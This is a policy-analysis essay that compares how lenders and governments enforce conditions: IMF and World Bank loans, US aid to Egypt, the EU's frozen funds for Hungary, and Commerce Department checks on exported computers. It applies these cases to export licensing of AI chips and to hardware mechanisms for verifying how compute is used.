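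Governments sign IMF loan agreements because they need the money and expect the IMF to waive some of the conditions they cannot meet. One loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the IMF's official historian later said that nobody had expected Indonesia to meet them all.

The researchers tested the argument by checking whether programmes with more binding conditions in their first year were more likely to end early, and found that they were. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of conditions raised the likelihood of a permanent interruption by at least 2.4%, or by at least 11.5% when the researchers used a method designed to separate the effect of the conditions from that of other features of the country, such as a lack of political will. The more conditions the Board waived, the less likely a programme was to end early.

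The statistics support the link between many conditions and failure better than they support the account of rivalry inside the IMF, which rests mostly on interviews and documents. The argument is also in some tension with the outcomes. If governments sign because they expect leniency, many of them were badly mistaken, since over a third of programmes ended for good. And the earlier study of 51 interruptions found that politics, economic shocks and natural disasters, rather than programme design, were to blame for governments' policy failures.

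Reinsberg and colleagues found no significant link between permanent interruptions and voting with the United States at the UN. Voting with the United States did not matter in Stone's data either. The ties that did matter there were US aid, voting with France, and membership of the franc zone or the Commonwealth. Reinsberg and colleagues tested none of these, and used total aid from all donors rather than US aid. Their results also hint at patronage. More conditions led to more failures only among loans that IMF management had not hurried through, and only when the big shareholder governments were relatively divided. The researchers suggest that powerful governments and IMF managers rescue the programmes they care about, for instance by arranging waivers.

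#### The reaction of private lenders

A government whose programme is interrupted can lose creditworthiness as well as the missing tranche. In their later paper, Reinsberg and colleagues found that investors' ratings of a country's creditworthiness fell by an average of 1.77 points, or about 27% of a standard deviation, when its programme ended early. Temporary interruptions had no detectable effect. Monthly data on 30 emerging economies also show a rise in the interest governments pay above the US rate, but the rise is statistically weak and fades quickly.

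The researchers think that governments can get trapped in a cycle. Too many demands for structural reform, such as privatisation, lead governments to breach their conditions, which interrupts the programme. Private lenders then lose confidence, and the government has to return to the IMF, which attaches more conditions. Countries in the data had six programmes on average, and only 10% of programmes went to first-time borrowers. Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had 13 each. The researchers measured the first steps of this cycle but inferred the last, that costlier borrowing sends governments back to the IMF, from other research.

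### Conditions met on paper

A lender can follow its rules for paying every tranche and still get very little reform. World Bank evaluators reported that African governments had fully met 73% of the conditions in their policy loans between 1980 and 1990, and had at least substantially met 87%. Yet when the Bank later assessed whether each country had carried out its reforms, it judged compliance very poor in 14 of 37 countries. Those 14 had received $4.3 billion, equivalent to a third of total lending to the region.

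*The importance of a better design of conditionality for improving implementation*, by Mosley, Noorbakhsh and Paloni, explains how both assessments can be true. A government can meet the minor conditions and neglect the important ones. It can carry out a reform and cancel its effect with another measure, or reverse it soon after the money arrives. If the Bank wants to lend anyway, it can attach a long list of conditions that are easy or already met. Mosley and colleagues had heard this called "Christmas-lights conditionality". The later assessment takes such tricks into account but relies on evaluators' judgement. It also matches money to countries rather than to tranches, so it does not show how much the Bank paid out after it knew of a breach.

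Pakistan's import tariffs illustrate the second trick. The Express Tribune's *World Bank’s policy loans worth $900m fail to achieve goals* reports that Pakistan was supposed to cut its average tariff from 14.4% to 12% by mid-2016. In March 2016 the average was 13.4%. The number of product categories subject to a separate "regulatory duty" had also risen from 105 to 568 in one year, and the evaluators concluded that Pakistan had not reduced protection. The Bank does sometimes refuse to pay. On another occasion, The Express Tribune reported that the Bank had cancelled $188 million for Pakistan and withheld a further $147 million because of unmet conditions. Pakistan's finance minister had asked the United States to help speed up the loans.

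Kenya started structural reforms in the 1980s but achieved little until the 1990s, according to *Kenya's reform experience*. It still borrows on conditions. Mwanaspoti's *Inside the World Bank's tough terms for new loans to Kenya* lists more than ten for the third instalment of a policy loan, including the disclosure of public officials' personal interests. In *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality*, Collier concluded that the Bank's conditions had largely failed to bring about reform in poor countries, and that governments that did change their policies had chosen to do so themselves.

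#### Payment after the reform

In response, development banks now usually make a series of smaller loans instead of one loan in several tranches, and approve each loan only after the government has completed its prior actions. The Evaluation Cooperation Group says they did this mainly because of problems with the older loans. The Asian Development Bank introduced the new kind of loan in 1999 and has mostly used it since 2008. The success rate of its policy loans rose from 37% in 1999–2007 to 88% in 2008–17.

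The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The Evaluation Cooperation Group warns that it is hard to attribute progress to the type of loan. It also notes that, when governments act before approval, a bank can count a loan as successful as soon as it approves the payment. Prior actions make it harder for a government to take the money and do nothing, but the government can still reverse the reform afterwards, and a bank that is keen to lend can still ask for an easy one.

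#### Fewer conditions or softer ones

If a bank sets a condition that is easy to meet, it doesn't have to decide whether to enforce it. Winter, Cormier and colleagues examined how often this happens in *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (2025) by analysing the wording of conditions in 3,641 World Bank loans from 1995 to 2021. Earlier researchers had mostly counted conditions, which can be misleading. A 2017 loan to Serbia had only one condition, but it required public announcements of at least 20 tenders to privatise companies. A 2014 loan to Argentina had more than 60 conditions, many of them as vague as "increasing policy coordination".

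The researchers chose a set of strict words, such as "enact", "audit" and "privatize", and a set of lenient ones, such as "facilitate", "study" and "promote". A computer model scored every other word by how similar its usual contexts were to those of the two sets. They then averaged the word scores within each sentence and added up these averages to get the loan's score.

Countries that voted with the United States got fewer conditions, as earlier studies had found, but those conditions were no more lenient. Timing within the Bank's financial year mattered more. Loans approved in the last three months, when the number of approvals jumps, had more lenient wording. Winter and colleagues take this as a sign that staff relax their demands when they need to get money out before the year ends. For policy loans alone, the estimated effect is similar in size but not statistically significant. The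 researchers found no clear link between the strictness of a new loan and how well the borrower's previous loans had turned out.

These findings concern the conditions the Bank sets, so they do not overturn Kilby's conclusions about what it pays out. They do weaken the objection that countries friendly to the US kept their money because their conditions were vaguer. It is still possible to object that those countries had fewer conditions.

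### From loans to chips

Buyers of AI chips, like borrowers, usually come back, because chips age and a data-centre company needs the next generation to stay competitive. A government that licenses exports can therefore threaten to withhold future chips, just as the IMF can threaten to withhold the next programme. But the loan record suggests that repeated dealings do little by themselves to make such a threat believable. Nine in ten IMF programmes went to countries that had borrowed before, and well over half of all programmes still stalled. A borrower's history matters only if the lender acts on it, and the World Bank apparently did not write stricter conditions for countries whose earlier loans had gone badly.

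Patrons may be a bigger problem for chips than for loans. When the United States wanted the IMF to treat an ally leniently, it had to work through a Board that included other governments. Stone proposed giving the IMF more independence from its members. BIS is part of the government that manages the alliance, so there is no separate institution to make independent. An ally that has broken a licence condition can appeal directly to the people who decide whether to enforce it.

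The pressure to pay out loans and the pressure to sell chips fall on different people. At the World Bank, the staff who write the conditions also need to get loans approved. A chip seller does not write the licence conditions, and the licensing official has no budget to use up by June, so the official feels pressure to approve a sale only if the seller lobbies for it. Licences with too many conditions could also cause trouble. A data-centre company can probably keep chips in one building, but if its licence also requires it to trace the ultimate owner of every customer, it may fail to comply, just as an honest government fails to meet 117 loan conditions. The licensing agency would then have to either punish a company that had tried to comply or excuse a breach.

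The most important difference is that after a cut-off, a borrower must still repay what it has received, while a chip buyer keeps its chips. Suppose a country has received two of three $100 million tranches when it breaches a condition. The lender withholds the third, and the country still owes $200 million. In the invented chip licence described earlier, the buyer had received and paid for 7,500 of 10,000 chips when it breached its conditions. It owed nothing and could go on using those chips for as long as they lasted. Stopping deliveries late in a chip contract is therefore a weaker penalty than stopping payments late in a loan, unless the buyer badly needs spare parts, software updates or newer chips. Rented computing power is different again, because the supplier can switch it off at any time.

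A lender can also be more lenient because it wants to be repaid. Kilby mentions "defensive lending", in which a bank pays out a new tranche so that the borrower can keep up payments on its old loans. A chip seller that has already been paid has no such reason to overlook a breach.

The two kinds of breach also harm different people. If a government fails to privatise a company or cut a subsidy, most of the consequences, good or bad, fall on its own citizens, and the lender may decide that stopping the money would hurt them more. If a buyer passes chips to a foreign army, the harm may fall on the country that licensed the sale. That country has a stronger motive to act than the World Bank had, if it finds out in time. The IMF can track a deficit or a fall in reserves through regular statistics, but there are no published statistics on where chips are moved after a sale.

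## Legal waivers and partial release: US military aid and EU funds

Kilby's evidence that the World Bank was lenient with some borrowers was indirect. The evidence is more direct for two arrangements between governments. The United States ties part of its military aid to Egypt to human rights, and the European Union (EU) has held back billions of euros from Hungary over corruption and the independence of its courts. The United States also wanted Egypt's help in the Middle East, and the EU also needed Hungary's vote.

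A payer that wants to release money can either waive a condition, as the IMF's Board sometimes does, and so admit that it is unmet, or certify that the recipient has met it. US officials can do either with Egypt's aid. The EU certified that Hungary had met its conditions when it released about €10 billion in 2023.

### The human-rights conditions on Egypt's aid

The United States has given Egypt over $90 billion since 1946, and the sums grew after Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2026), the spending law for the 2026 financial year provides $1.375 billion in military aid. The State Department must hold back $320 million of this, or 23%, unless the secretary of state makes several findings about human rights. The other $1.055 billion does not depend on those findings.

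The secretary can still release the money with a waiver if the findings can't be made. The secretary has to decide that the funds are necessary for counterterrorism, border security or preventing the spread of weapons, or that releasing them is "otherwise important to the national security interest". These grounds are broad enough to justify a waiver in almost any year when Egypt is useful to the United States. The secretary must also justify the waiver in detail and explain why the requirements cannot be met.

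Congress has changed these terms repeatedly. From 2014, the annual laws let the administration exempt money for counterterrorism and border security from the holdback (Sharp, *Egypt*, 2022). The 2015 law added a national-security waiver that could remove the democracy conditions altogether, and the secretary of state used it that May (Congressional Research Service, *Egypt*, 2015). For some years the holdback was 15% of the military aid, and the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2018) describes a bill to raise it to 25%.

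Some members of Congress wanted to limit the waiver. Under a 2022 House bill that Sharp describes, the State Department would have held back $300 million and could have waived the conditions on no more than $170 million. Egypt would have had to meet the conditions to receive the remaining $130 million. The 2026 law, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, has no such cap, and the human-rights requirements now appear in an accompanying explanatory statement instead of the law's text.

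### How much Egypt lost

| Money or decision | Subject to human-rights conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 money | $195 million of $1.3 billion | Waiver for the whole $195 million in August 2017 |
| 2020–23 money, all four years | Roughly $1.3 billion of $5.2 billion | $750 million withheld or moved to other uses |
| Decision in 2023 | About a quarter of the year's aid | Waiver, but with part of the money withheld |
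| Decision in September 2024 | About a quarter of the year's aid | Waiver, and the full $1.3 billion granted |
| 2026 money | $320 million of $1.375 billion | No decision reported by February 2026 |

The $750 million figure comes from the Congressional Research Service. The sums beside it are estimates that assume Egypt was due its usual $1.3 billion a year, about a quarter of it conditional. On those assumptions, Egypt lost over half of the conditional money and about 14% of the total, so the conditions were enforced a good deal more than the waivers alone would suggest.

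Congress was probably responsible for some of the $750 million, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to the Biden administration and Congress together. In *Egypt*, Sharp (2023) put the amount diverted over the previous two years at $335 million, which leaves $415 million for later decisions. The State Department withheld only part of the conditional money in 2023 and none in 2024. Since only about $325 million a year was conditional, the 2023 decision cannot account for the whole $415 million. Most likely, Congress blocked money the department had been willing to release.

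In 2024, during the war in Gaza, Secretary of State Antony Blinken found that Egypt had only partly met the requirements but waived them "in the U.S. national security interest", according to *Citing Gaza Help, Blinken Waives Human Rights Conditions on Aid to Egypt*. Egypt had been mediating for months between Israel and Hamas. Class FM's *US grants Egypt $1.3 billion in military aid, overriding rights conditions* adds that humanitarian aid for Gaza also passed through Egypt.

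Critics accuse the government of President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of widespread abuses, including torture and enforced disappearances. Sisi denies holding political prisoners and says the authorities promote rights by providing jobs and housing. The State Department agreed that Egypt had fallen short on rights, but it issued the waiver because it considered Egypt's help with Gaza more important, which the critics disputed.

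Gaza was only one of the things that made withholding expensive. Egypt gives US Navy ships fast passage through the Suez Canal. All the military aid pays for weapons and services from American contractors, so they lose business when Washington holds it back. Egypt also has other places to shop. The Congressional Research Service notes reports of Egyptian interest in Chinese fighter jets, and the two countries held an 18-day military exercise in 2025. (Egypt did drop an earlier plan to buy Russian jets after US officials threatened sanctions.)

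Other US decisions gave Egypt little reason to fear a wider cut-off. Between October 2023 and July 2025 the State Department notified Congress of $12 billion in proposed arms sales to Egypt, equal to more than nine years of military aid. When President Trump paused foreign aid worldwide for 90 days in 2025, the military grants to Egypt and Israel were exempt. Egypt could reasonably expect to lose, in a bad year, only part of the quarter of its military aid that carried conditions.

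### Hungary's frozen funds

The EU pays "cohesion" money to its poorer regions, and after the pandemic it set up a separate recovery fund. *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister for 16 years until 2026, weakened the checks on government power. In 2022 the EU froze billions in funding for Hungary under several sets of rules, each with its own test.

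| Money | What Hungary had to put right | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion funds suspended to protect the EU budget | Corruption, conflicts of interest, public procurement | €6.3 billion | €4.2 billion released in October 2026; most of the rest had expired |
| Cohesion funds tied to the courts | Judicial independence | About €10.2 billion | Released in December 2023; European Parliament sued |
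| Recovery fund | 127 agreed measures | About €10 billion | Commission approved nearly all of it on 20 November |
| Other cohesion funds | Asylum rules, a child-protection law, academic freedom | About €2 billion | Blocked |

The first suspension needed a decision by the member governments in the Council, on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. But the Commission alone judged whether Hungary met the test for the courts, which was an "enabling condition" that a country must meet before it can draw on the funds concerned. According to Telex's *European Parliament to sue Commission over partial release of Hungary's frozen funds* (2024), this condition had blocked almost all of Hungary's €22 billion in cohesion funding. Outlets give different figures for the total frozen, partly because the same money could be subject to more than one condition.

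### The release of December 2023

On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary's judicial reforms met the enabling condition, which allowed Hungary to claim about €10.2 billion. eucrim's *Spotlight AG* notes that the Commission did not publish the decision. EU leaders were about to meet to decide on support for Ukraine, which required Orbán's consent. Reuters' *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release* reports that the Commission was then trying to get Hungary to lift its veto on €50 billion in aid for Ukraine.

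The Commission says the two matters were unrelated. At a court hearing in October 2025, it argued that Hungary had formally met the milestones on judicial independence, according to HotNews.ro's *Comisia Europeană a greșit când a deblocat 10 miliarde de euro*. Orbán's government could then cite this finding in its defence. Daily News Hungary's *European Affairs minister calls on EP groups* reports that János Bóka, Hungary's Europe minister, pointed out that the Commission had acknowledged the country's compliance.

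Members of the European Parliament from several parties disputed the Commission's account, saying that Hungary had not met the commitments and that the money was a bargaining chip, according to Casert's *EU parliament opens a court case over the decision to release funds*. The Parliament decided in March 2024 to sue the Commission.

Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the EU's top court, recommended in February 2026 that the judges annul the release. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) gives two main reasons: the Commission may not pay until the required laws are in force and effectively applied, and it must show in the decision itself that the country has satisfied each condition. HotNews.ro reports that Ćapeta also found no proper assessment of the independence of Hungary's Supreme Court or of appointments to its Constitutional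 Court.

Ćapeta did not, however, support the Parliament's claim that the Commission had misused its powers. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member who helped to start the lawsuit, went further than the opinion when he said it confirmed that the release was "illegal and politically motivated". Nobody has shown that the release was part of a trade, although the timing makes it look like one. The legal case can succeed without proof of a trade, because the certification was wrong whatever the motive if Hungary was not yet applying the reforms that December.

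The opinion does not bind the judges. Klubrádió's *Magyar Péter Brüsszelben*, from June 2026, gives that autumn as the expected date of the judgment, and eucrim's *Case C-225/24* lists an opinion but no judgment. If the court annuls the decision, the Commission would have to ask for the money back. If Hungary refused, the Commission could deduct the sum from other payments to Hungary, René Repasi, a member of the European Parliament and professor of EU law, told Politico, as cited by HotNews.ro.

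By then a new government, led by Péter Magyar, would be paying. Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026 on a promise to get the funds flowing again, and in June he asked the Parliament to withdraw the case or at least suspend it. He did not want Hungarians to lose money over the previous government's decisions. Klubrádió's correspondent found the Parliament's members divided. Some were content with the new government's commitments, while others wanted to see the reforms carried out first.

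### Years without the money

The December 2023 release was an exception in a long freeze. Hungary permanently lost more than €2 billion, about half at the end of 2024 and half at the end of 2025, because Orbán's government missed reform deadlines, according to stol.it's *EU-Kommission will Milliarden für Ungarn freigeben*. About €17 billion was still frozen in May 2026.

The EU also withheld most of the money Hungary requested when Orbán threatened to use the veto again in autumn 2025, this time against sanctions on Russian energy, Ukraine's bid for membership and a €140 billion loan plan for Kyiv. LB.ua's *Єврокомісія частково відмовила Угорщині у розблокуванні €545 млн* (2025) reports that Hungary asked for €545 million and the Commission released €163.5 million. The sum came from a rule that strategic projects receive 30% in advance, and a fixed percentage is harder to bargain over than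 a judgement about whether courts are independent. Hungary would have to repay the money if anyone proved misuse. Officials in Brussels hoped that keeping the rest frozen would preserve their influence over Orbán.

How well the freeze worked is hard to judge. Orbán's government made some judicial reforms but went without most of the money rather than meet the other conditions. Magyar then campaigned on a promise to recover the frozen funds, and Hungary's economy had been stagnant for years. But corruption was also an issue in its own right, and one election isn't enough to tell how many votes the freeze changed.

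The money came quickly after the election. On 29 May the Commission and Magyar agreed on a plan to release €16.4 billion if Hungary carried out reforms, most of them by the end of August. Hungary applied to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which Orbán had refused to do. It also strengthened its anti-corruption authority and began to wind up the trusts that Orbán's government had used to control universities. Magyar insisted that the deal was not connected to the opening of Ukraine's membership talks (Pala, 2026, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*).

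Hungary reported its anti-corruption measures on 9 September. According to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune deblocarea a 4,2 miliarde de euro*, the Commission assessed the measures and their implementation and concluded that Hungary had fixed the problems. Member governments approved the release of €4.2 billion on 13 October. In November, according to Ion (2026), *Ungaria, la un pas să primească 10 miliarde de euro din PNRR*, the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 measures required for the recovery money and part of the last, a review of its tax rules, which it had two months to finish. Payment still required the member governments' agreement.

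The Commission had much stronger grounds for releasing funds than in 2023, including a government that wanted the reforms. It also had a reason to be generous, because Hungary's prime minister was friendly and needed the money soon. Ćapeta's test is whether a country applies its new laws in practice, and laws a few months old can provide only limited evidence of that. The Commission did not certify everything, and about €2 billion stayed frozen over asylum, child protection and academic freedom, which Hungary promised to address by the end of the year.

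### Which decision leaves the better record

Ćapeta reads EU law as barring the Commission from paying while a condition is unmet. That rule is stricter than the American one, which allows waivers, but it gives officials who want to pay a reason to overstate what the recipient has done. Suppose ten payments fall due and the recipient has met the condition for six of them. A payer that is determined to pay all ten and can use waivers may certify six and waive the condition for the other four, which leaves a record of four unmet conditions. Without waivers, the same payer would have to certify all ten, and the record would show full compliance.

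The public therefore learns more about compliance from a waiver than from a finding that the conditions were met. Blinken's decision showed whether the State Department thought Egypt had met the requirements. In Hungary's case, the Commission's finding of compliance was itself disputed.

A certification is easier to challenge than a waiver, however. A court can examine whether Hungary was applying a law on judicial appointments in December 2023. But whether aid to Egypt is important to US national security is a political judgement, and showing that Egypt still tortures prisoners would not disprove it. Even so, a court can examine a certification properly only if the payer gives its reasons. The Commission did not publish its decision and, in Ćapeta's view, did not explain it adequately, so its certification was a poor record even though the Parliament could challenge it in court.

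Egypt also learns from a waiver that it can miss the conditions and still be paid if it is useful enough, while Hungary learns from a doubtful certification that passing a law may be enough, whether or not judges become more independent. A funder can avoid both kinds of decision by removing the condition, as a government does when it lifts an export-licence requirement for an ally. Officials then no longer have to record whether the ally would have met the condition.

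## Checking exported computers after delivery

By visiting the site, an inspector can often tell whether an exported computer is still where its buyer promised to keep it. In 1997 the US Congress ordered the Commerce Department to check every powerful computer that American companies sold to about 50 countries in this way. The department completed checks on just over a quarter of the first year's exports.

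### Four tiers of countries

The government had loosened its controls on these computers in January 1996. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), much as it now uses TPP for AI chips. It also sorted countries into four tiers by the risk of selling to them (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006).

| Tier | Countries | Rule from 1996 |
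|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and a few others | No licence needed |
| 2 | South America, much of South-East Asia, South Africa, parts of eastern Europe | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Egypt and others | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users, above 7,000 for civilians |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Almost no exports |

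In tier 3, a company could sell a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS without a licence if it judged that the buyer was a civilian. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the number of licences fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997. Some people in government and the industry thought that computer companies did not know enough to tell civilian buyers from military ones, particularly in China.

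GAO's follow-up report, *Export Controls* (1999), refers to unlicensed exports of computers in 1997 to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. The Chinese case involved a Sun Microsystems computer. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, one of Sun's Hong Kong distributors allegedly sold it to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army, and it was back in the United States by November 1997.

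Russia never returned the IBM computers at Sarov, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb (GAO counted 17 computers, McLoughlin and Fergusson 16). The United States at first insisted on their return, but after two years of negotiations Russia agreed to move them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. The heaviest penalty fell on the seller, an IBM subsidiary, which pleaded guilty to breaking export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

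Congress responded with a law that took effect on 18 November 1997. Exporters had to notify Commerce before selling a computer in the gap to a tier 3 country. Commerce and other agencies, including the Defense and State Departments, had ten days to object, and if any of them objected, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to carry out a post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to tier 3, whether or not it had needed a licence. The law set no deadline for these checks.

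The advance notices stopped some sales. Between February 1998 and March 1999, exporters submitted 938 notices, and agencies objected to 101. Commerce approved only 16 of the resulting licence applications and refused six. It returned the other 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Nine of the 101 buyers had already received a powerful computer without a licence under the earlier rules, which GAO took as a sign that the notices were identifying suspect buyers.

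### 390 exports and 104 checks

American companies exported 390 of these computers to tier 3 countries in the law's first year. GAO found that Commerce had completed checks on 104 of them, or 27%.

| Destination | Exported | Checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
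| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| 13 other countries | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| All | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Outside China, Commerce had checked just over half of the computers. Most of the others were on its schedule for the following year or awaiting action at an embassy. In China, Commerce thought it futile to ask to visit 187 of the 190 unchecked computers. Companies had shipped 105 of these before June 1998, while China was still refusing all such visits on grounds of sovereignty. That month the two governments reached a non-binding arrangement to allow visits under certain conditions. The other 82 computers arrived later but lacked the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required for a visit.

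China's refusal explains the 105. Commerce was partly responsible for the 82, because it did not publish a rule requiring exporters to obtain the certificate until January 1999, seven months after the arrangement. If Commerce had made the certificate a prior action from the start, exporters could not have shipped the computers without it, and inspectors would at least have had grounds to ask for a visit.

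Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, but the computers checked were far from a random sample of the 390. They included almost none of those in China, where the government had kept inspectors away and agencies had raised more objections to proposed sales than anywhere else. Had the sample been random, Commerce could have been 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the 390 would fail a check.

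The perfect score also left out a check that was still unfinished. In that check, Commerce found that two computers shipped to a distributor had apparently gone on to a military user, in violation of export rules, and it opened an investigation. Adding those two computers to the 104 would have made the record two bad results out of 106. Nobody knew whether the remaining 284 computers were where they should be.

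### What a visitor can see

Commerce checked exported computers by sending agents from the United States, usually in pairs and for two or three weeks at a time, or by using commercial officers from US embassies. Under its guidelines, they were to record the computer's serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded it. If the buyer had resold the computer, they were to get the new address and the name of a contact. They had to judge whether the owner was using it for the stated purpose, and find out whether anyone had remote access and why. They also looked at the security around it, since a commercial firm with unusually strict security might be doing secret work. Other warning signs were military ownership and any involvement in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

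A matching serial number is good evidence that the right computer is in the room, but inspectors have much weaker evidence of how it is used, because a computer looks the same whether it is forecasting the weather or modelling explosions. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, told GAO that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing. The inspectors had no special computer training that would have helped them find out. Experts could have analysed the data on the computer, but this would have been expensive and intrusive.

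Some licences gave the government stronger rights, which could include visiting the buyer at short notice, reviewing the programs on the computer, or monitoring it electronically from a distance. Commerce officials told GAO that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did, and that the exporter was ultimately responsible for monitoring these safeguards.

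Exporters were poorly placed to check computers after delivery. One company gave the government statements from its resellers instead of from the computers' eventual users, and listed the purpose of several machines as "resale". Another did better by requiring its resellers, by contract, to identify the final user. Britain, France and Germany did not admit American inspectors, so their governments made the checks themselves and passed on the results. The quality of those checks depended on how much each government cared about a condition set by another country.

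Commerce complained that the visits took staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. When GAO asked for evidence, Commerce could not name a check elsewhere that it had missed for lack of staff, or say when the visits would become impossible.

### When ordinary computers passed the threshold

McLoughlin and Fergusson show that Commerce was right about the direction of the technology. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. By then, a law that required a visit to every exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS would have covered ordinary office computers.

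The government dealt with this mainly by raising the thresholds. In October 1999 Congress allowed the threshold for checks to rise with the threshold for advance notices, which rose to 6,500 MTOPS in early 2000. The licence threshold for tier 3 buyers rose from 7,000 MTOPS for civilians in 1996 to 190,000 for all buyers in 2002. Even so, a Commerce official testified in January 2002 that about 700 checks were outstanding. Some were for computers that had become too slow to be worth controlling, but Chinese authorities had also refused access to advanced computers with possible military uses. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep the law's requirements.

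Commerce took a different approach in 2007 with the Validated End-User programme. Officials vet a foreign company once, and suppliers can then send it certain controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. In return, the company agrees to reporting duties and on-site reviews. This saves paperwork, but officials no longer examine each sale, so the later reviews matter more. In a 2008 report on chipmaking equipment sent to China, GAO criticised Commerce for starting the programme there without a specific agreement with the Chinese government on these reviews. Commerce could not be sure its officials would be allowed in, the same problem it had faced with the 82 computers. In 2024 BIS extended the programme to data centres in some other countries that wanted to buy AI chips.

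### The 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong

BIS still relies on visits to buyers. Its specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky exports, and an officer abroad visits the buyer. A specialist then recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means that the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" means that something is wrong, and "unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or could not be found. If the rating is unfavourable or unverified, BIS is supposed to act, for instance by putting the buyer on a watch list so that future licence applications get closer scrutiny.

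The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, examined post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. Between October 2019 and September 2024, American companies made 9,349,553 exports there, and BIS approved 642 of these checks, or about one for every 14,600 exports. BIS never carried out 23 of them, so it actually checked about one in 15,100.

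It would be a mistake to read this as the chance that BIS will catch someone diverting AI chips. The 9.35 million exports include goods of every kind, and most of them are harmless. BIS also aims its checks at the shipments it suspects. Suppose that 2,000 of the exports went astray and that a tenth of the 642 checks fell on them. BIS would have visited about 64 of the 2,000, or 3.2%, which is more than 400 times the overall rate. The real number is unknown, and even a well-aimed visit may miss a breach. In addition, chips that smugglers take into China through another country appear in US records as exports to that other country, where they are outside the scope of this audit. (The published version also hides which goods the 23 missed checks concerned.)

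The audit gives more detail on what BIS did after choosing a shipment to check. Of the 642 checks, 99 (15%) were still open in BIS's case-tracking system long after they should have been closed. These included the 23 checks that no officer had carried out, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows ten days for this if the result is favourable and five if it is not. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years.

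In 13 of the neglected files, the check had an unsatisfactory result but BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list. In five, specialists had not opened the preliminary investigation that should have followed. Not all 13 buyers had necessarily broken a rule, since an unsatisfactory result can mean only that the officer could not finish the check. But a licensing official who later saw one of those names on an application would have had no warning from the watch list. BIS already had the information it needed to act, so more visits would not have solved this problem.

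The backlog built up partly because the case-tracking system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to open each record to see whether anything was overdue. Senior managers did not know about the backlog until the auditors told them. BIS then flagged the buyers in the 23 missed checks for extra scrutiny. In the 13 unsatisfactory cases, it added the parties to the watch list, opened investigations, or did both. The auditors had found similar weaknesses a month earlier in an audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, including supervisors who did not consistently make sure that staff followed up on suspected violations.

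BIS accepted both recommendations: that supervisors track each check from approval to closure, and that they report on progress to the head of enforcement. It rejected the overall finding that its enforcement for China and Hong Kong was inadequate, arguing that these checks are only one part of its work. That is a fair point, since BIS also has agents who pursue criminal and civil cases, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General answered that the checks are still BIS's main way of verifying that goods have stayed where they should. BIS also blamed the previous administration for weak enforcement, although the period under audit began during Donald Trump's first term.

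### Checks built into chips and data centres

Inspectors in the 1990s often had to find a single machine, but inspectors at an AI data centre may have to account for thousands of chips and their remote users. Engineers have therefore proposed ways for the equipment itself to produce evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. Some, such as site inspections and customer records, need no new hardware. The paper rates each mechanism as deployable now, deployable in the near term, in need of research, or speculative, based on published work rather than new tests. Where sources disagreed, it uses the more cautious one.

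| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Chips are present on the day | Where they are between visits | Now |
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Use of other companies' chips or the customer's own | Now |
| Power monitoring | A site is doing a lot of computing | Whether the work is AI or, say, climate modelling | Now, for rough detection |
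| Workload classification | A job has the typical pattern of AI training | The purpose of the model | Now, if users cooperate |
| Location by signal delay | A chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Who is using it | Near term, in software |
| Operation counter on the chip | How much computing the chip has done | What the computing was for | Needs research |
| Secure area inside the chip | Facts about a program, without revealing the program | Facts about training across many chips, so far | Needs research |

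The methods ready now mostly show where chips are and how hard they are working, while methods that could confirm what a user did with them are less mature. In one study that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested how well it works when users do not cooperate. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and an inspector would need counters that are much harder to alter. Another group of researchers estimated that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop counters and similar features, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them.

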